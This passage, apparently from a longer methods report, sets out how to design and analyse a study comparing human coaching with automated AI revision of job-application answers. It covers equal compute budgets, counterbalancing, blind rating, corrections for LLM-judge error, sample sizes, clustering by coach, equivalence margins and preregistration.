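Token counts should include what the model reads as well as what it writes. Mirzaei found that with best-of-eight, the model read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for every token it wrote, because it had to reread eight full solutions to choose one. With repeated sampling and a vote, it read only 0.22 to 0.37. Counting both kinds of token increased best-of-eight's largest deficit from 14.1 to 16.8 points.

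Giving every method the same resource limit doesn't ensure that they use equal resources, because methods may use different shares of the limit. It is better to compare them at the level of resources each one actually uses, as Mirzaei did. The service can set a time limit for the coaches and record the minutes they spend. In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave both conditions 15 minutes and the same limit on turns. But both conditions included a person, so the experiment compares two ways of organising collaboration and cannot show what the person adds to an automated system.

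Every arm should also have the same stopping rule. If the closed loop stops as soon as its own score is high while the coach always works for three rounds, the comparison mixes the value of coaching with the effect of stopping early. If every arm runs for three rounds, the researchers can save each intermediate draft and have it rated after the revision is finished, so that the ratings don't affect it. Those ratings can show whether fewer rounds would have done as well.

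### Assigning coaches

All seven versions of an answer start from the same draft, but no coach should work on the same answer twice, because a coach who has read the record can't forget it when she later has to judge without it. The three arms with live coaching therefore need three different coaches for each answer.

In a study with 42 coaches, each coach can work on five answers in each of three roles. The roles can be ordered in six ways, so researchers can randomly assign seven coaches to each order. *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025) describes the same arrangement for three conditions, in which people worked alone, with paper instructions, or with an AI agent. If the tasks also differ, researchers should balance them too. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) used four sequences so that each of two programming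 tasks appeared equally often with and without AI, and equally often first and second.

Balancing the order spreads the effects of practice and fatigue evenly across the arms, but it doesn't remove every kind of carry-over. A coach who begins with the record may learn which details the model usually needs and may then give better criticism without the record. If coaches who begin without the record carry over less learning, the comparison is biased even when the order is balanced.

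A long break between conditions may reduce carry-over, but people drop out. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants worked with and without AI in sessions 28 days apart, and 17 of the 68 missed the second session. A test found no significant carry-over (p = 0.554), but with only 51 people left it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The careers service could instead repeat its analysis using only each coach's first role, where carry-over between roles is impossible. This would use only a third of the coaching sessions, so the estimates would be less precise, but a large change from the main result would be a warning of carry-over.

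Coaches' skill also varies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends measuring expertise and familiarity with AI in advance and randomising within groups of similar people. The service could ask each coach to rank some old answers whose quality is already known, then spread strong and weak judges evenly over the six orders. If it recruited only its best coaches, it would not learn what to expect from whoever is on duty.

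### Rating the answers

Recruiters should rate how convincing each answer is without knowing which arm it came from. They should see the versions in random order, with the same formatting, and no recruiter should rate two versions of the same answer. The coaches can't be blind to their role, but a colleague can blind the analyst by replacing the names of the arms with letters.

A separate checker compares each claim in the answer with the applicant's record and marks it as supported, contradicted or missing from the record. The recruiters don't see the record, because it might lead them to favour a true answer even if it reads badly. The researchers should report the checker's results and the recruiters' ratings separately, as well as the combined pass rate, so that the service can tell whether coaching only reduced false claims or also improved the ratings.

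A claim missing from the record may still be true, since 15 minutes is not enough to cover everything. The applicant can say afterwards whether it is true, as long as she doesn't know which version contained it.

#### How judge errors change the result

Seven versions of 210 answers make 1,470 to rate, so the service may want an LLM judge to replace most of the recruiters. In the comparison between the informed automated arm and the coach who does both, suppose only the coached version passes for 16% of the answers and only the automated version passes for 4%. That makes 42 discordant pairs, of which the coached version wins about 34, or 80%.

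Now suppose that the judge picks the right winner in 60% of these pairs, whichever arm it came from. The coached version will appear to win

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56,

or 56% of the time. The true split of about 34 to 8 gives a p-value below 0.001 on an exact test, but the judge will see about 24 to 18, with a p-value of 0.44. It would take roughly 540 discordant pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 56% win rate, compared with about 20 for the true rate of 80%.

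Errors that favour one arm can reverse the result. Suppose the coached version is better in 80% of pairs, but the judge recognises only half of those wins and 90% of the automated version's. The coached version will then appear to win only 42% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1). This judge is right in 58% of pairs, almost as often as the first one, so a single accuracy figure would not reveal the problem. The judge that often preferred revisions with uncorrected errors shows that such a bias is realistic.

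*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which using an LLM judge reversed the ranking of two real models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, it appeared to be 12.7 points less accurate, with a 95% interval from −17.3 to −7.9. A larger sample judged the same way would only have made the wrong ranking look more certain.

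#### Correcting for the judge

If researchers know how often the judge is right about each arm's wins, they can reverse the calculation. Let *a* be the chance that it recognises a win by the coached version, *b* the chance that it recognises a win by the automated version, and *p* the coached version's apparent win rate. The true rate is then

(*p* + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1).

The Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from the study of imperfect medical tests, gives 80% for both judges above, since (0.56 + 0.6 − 1)/0.2 and (0.42 + 0.9 − 1)/0.4 are both 0.8. But dividing by a small number also magnifies the random error. With 42 pairs, the first judge's 56% has a standard error of about 8 points, which the correction raises to about 38 points. This makes the corrected figure useless, even if *a* and *b* are known exactly.

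People have to estimate the judge's error rates by checking some of its decisions, and this adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes both this uncertainty and the uncertainty from scoring a limited number of answers. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers, rejects 70% of wrong ones and accepts half of all answers. If people check its decisions on 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the 95% interval for the true pass rate is about 21 points wide, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of answers. Checking more wrong answers and fewer right ones would narrow the interval for the same amount of work, because this judge makes more mistakes on wrong answers.

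The judge's error rates also have to be measured separately for each arm. In Fiedler's biology example, Mistral Large was barely better than chance at judging Gemma's answers but noticeably better at judging Qwen's. A correction that assumed the same error rates for both models moved the estimate from −12.7 to −33.0 points. PPI++, a method used with separate checks for each model, gave an estimate of +14.9 points, which had the right sign but was still too large.

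PPI++ starts with the average human rating on the checked answers. It then adjusts this average if the judge scores the unchecked answers higher or lower than the checked ones. If the judge is poor, the method gives this adjustment little weight. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that PPI++ gave moderately wide intervals, while the Rogan–Gladen intervals in one set of tests averaged 76 to 96 points, too wide to be of much use.

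With only 210 pairs in the main comparison, the careers service can avoid most of this. Suppose the judge gives different verdicts on the two versions for 60 answers and the same verdict for the other 150. People should check all 60, because most of the discordant pairs are probably there. They should also check a random 50 of the other 150, because the judge may have missed some differences, and count each of those 50 three times to represent the full 150. The final estimate then comes entirely from human verdicts, and the judge's verdicts only determine which answers people check.

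### How many answers the study needs

The number of pairs depends on the difference the researchers want to detect and on how often the arms disagree. If *d* is the share of discordant pairs and *δ* is the difference in pass rates, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold requires about

(1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − *δ*²))² / *δ*²

pairs. With discordant rates of 16% and 4%, *d* is 0.20 and *δ* is 0.12, which gives 107 pairs. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses a slightly simpler formula that gives 102. The exact McNemar test is more cautious, and its power with 107 pairs is a little below 80%.

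Kotawala also warns about the common shortcut of taking the sample size per group from a calculator for unpaired data and multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the two arms. With several popular calculators, this gives about half the required number of pairs when the difference is small. In our example it would give 51 pairs, leaving the study with only about an even chance of detecting the 12-point difference.

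A two-sided test is more suitable here than a one-sided test because human input can also make an answer worse, and the careers service would want to know if it did. A one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit from coaching, would need 84 pairs. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided test to check whether a change to a model has reduced its accuracy, where only a loss matters.

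The same number of answers can be enough for one comparison and too few for another. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes this point about video question-answering methods. With 107 pairs, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 12 points if the arms disagree on 20% of answers, or about 6 points if they disagree on 5%.

The report should give the number of wins for each method as well as the net difference. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a method fixes eight of 20 items and breaks one, for a net gain of seven and an exact p-value of 0.04. If it fixed 12 and broke five, the net gain would be the same, but the p-value would be 0.14.

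#### When one coach contributes several results

These formulas assume that the pairs are independent. If each coach works on five answers in the arm where she does both, a good coach may raise all five results. Suppose that the gains on two answers by the same coach have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average gain is then larger by a factor of

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8.

The same factor applies if each person contributes five ratings with that correlation. The study therefore needs 1.8 times as many pairs, 193 instead of 107, so the service recruited 210 applicants. If each coach worked on only two answers in that arm, the factor would be 1.2 and 129 answers would be enough, but the service would need 65 coaches.

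The analysis should treat coaches, not answers, as the independent units when estimating uncertainty. One way is to resample coaches, keeping each coach's answers together, and recalculate the difference each time. The ratings in Ling and colleagues' study of business briefs needed this adjustment. Ratings from the same recruiter are not independent either, and it helps if each recruiter rates equal numbers of answers from every arm.

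Accounting for related questions can greatly increase the standard error. Miller found that it rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points on the DROP reading test when he accounted for questions that shared a passage. Kotawala examined nine comparisons between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. Four had too little data to support the displayed gap when he treated every question as independent, and six did when he grouped questions by subject.

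Running the loop several times on each answer also improves precision, though less than recruiting more applicants would. In Miller's example, where question difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, two runs per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. The researchers have to average the repeated runs for each applicant before the analysis, because counting them as separate answers would exaggerate the sample size. These averages are no longer pass or fail, so the researchers would then use an interval on the paired differences instead of McNemar's test.

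### Claims of no difference

A non-significant difference between the coach who does both and the informed loop wouldn't show that coaching is useless. To show that, the service needs an equivalence test, in which the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie within a margin chosen in advance.

The service can base its margin on costs. If it values each additional successful answer at $80, a $4 coaching session must raise the pass rate by at least 5 points to be worth the money. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) instead uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale because this is about 0.2 standard deviations and less than the usual disagreement between annotators. A user may still care about a difference of that size.

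Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives the number of pairs required for an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when the true difference is zero:

6.18 × *d* / *m*²,

where *m* is the margin. If the arms disagree on 20% of answers, a 5-point margin requires 495 pairs, or 891 after the adjustment for coaches. A 10-point margin would require only 223 after the adjustment, but the service would then be calling coaching useless when it might raise the pass rate by almost 10 points. The study of 210 answers can detect a fairly large benefit but can't rule out a small, worthwhile one.

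Two systems with nearly equal average scores can also differ on many individual items. Singh compared two ways of compressing a model to save memory. Their accuracy on 1,000 mathematics problems differed by 0.58 points, but 9.1% of answers changed from right to wrong and 8.5% changed from wrong to right. Confirming equivalence within 2 points would have required 2,730 problems. He also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none had a margin set in advance.

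A difference can be statistically significant and still lie within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points between the two languages. A paired test found a significant difference for four of the 12 models, but none was larger than 4.8 points, and all 12 models met the standard for equivalence.

Researchers need the same kind of test to show that extra computation has stopped helping. For example, they could compare three rounds of the closed loop with twelve. If the results disagree on 10% of answers, a 5-point margin requires 248 pairs. But equal results would show only that rewriting has stopped helping, so the evaluation should also include repeated sampling with increasing amounts of compute. If the informed arm scores clearly higher than the closed loop, the closed loop didn't stop improving simply because the ratings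 had reached their maximum.

### Subgroups and registration

If facts help because they are missing from the draft, the informed arm's advantage over the closed loop should be close to zero when the draft already contains them. To test this, an assistant who doesn't know the purpose of the study can compare each draft with the record before any revision and sort the drafts into complete and incomplete ones. If the advantage is just as large for the complete drafts as for the incomplete ones, missing facts can't explain it.

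The researchers have to compare the informed arm's advantage on incomplete drafts directly with its advantage on complete drafts. Suppose the advantage is 14 points on incomplete drafts (p = 0.03) and 10 points on complete drafts (p = 0.12). Only the first is statistically significant, but the 4-point difference between them could easily be due to chance. Detecting a difference between the two advantages takes about four times as many answers as detecting an overall advantage of the same size. With two equal groups, each group's estimate has twice the variance of the overall estimate, so the difference between them has four times the variance of the overall estimate.

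*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends registering the subgroups, outcomes and analysis in advance. The careers service should also register its main comparison, its margin, its stopping rule and its reasons for excluding an answer. The main comparison is between the coach who does both and the informed automated arm, and the service can apply the Holm correction to the others. Without such a plan, the service could make 21 pairwise comparisons among the seven arms and repeat each for several outcomes and subgroups, and a few would look significant by chance.

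The same guidelines propose a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, because early results can mislead a young field. The main comparison would then need 328 answers instead of 193. That may be excessive for a careers service deciding how to use its coaches, since it can easily change its decision later. The stricter threshold makes more sense for a published claim that human judgement improves model outputs in general.

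### The comparison each claim requires

| Claim | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated revision helps | closed loop and the unchanged draft, rated again | the closed loop passes more often |
| Context matters | informed automated arm and closed loop | the informed arm passes more often, mainly on drafts that lack the facts |
| A person has to supply the context | informed automated arm and tool-assisted loop | the informed arm passes more often, and the missing facts are not in the files |
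| Judgement matters without the facts | coach who only judges and closed loop | the coached version passes more often |
| Judgement matters once the facts are known | coach who does both and coach who only supplies facts, with the informed automated arm as a check | the coach who does both passes more often than either |
| Facts make judgement more useful | the gain from judgement with the facts and the gain without them | the first gain is clearly larger |
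| Coaching is worth its cost | coach who does both and the best informed loop at the same cost | the coached version passes more often by at least the margin |
| Coaching adds nothing useful | coach who does both and informed automated arm | the 90% interval lies within a margin chosen in advance |
| Compute has run out | closed loop with few and many rounds, and repeated sampling with small and large budgets | both 90% intervals lie within the margin, while the informed arm still scores higher |
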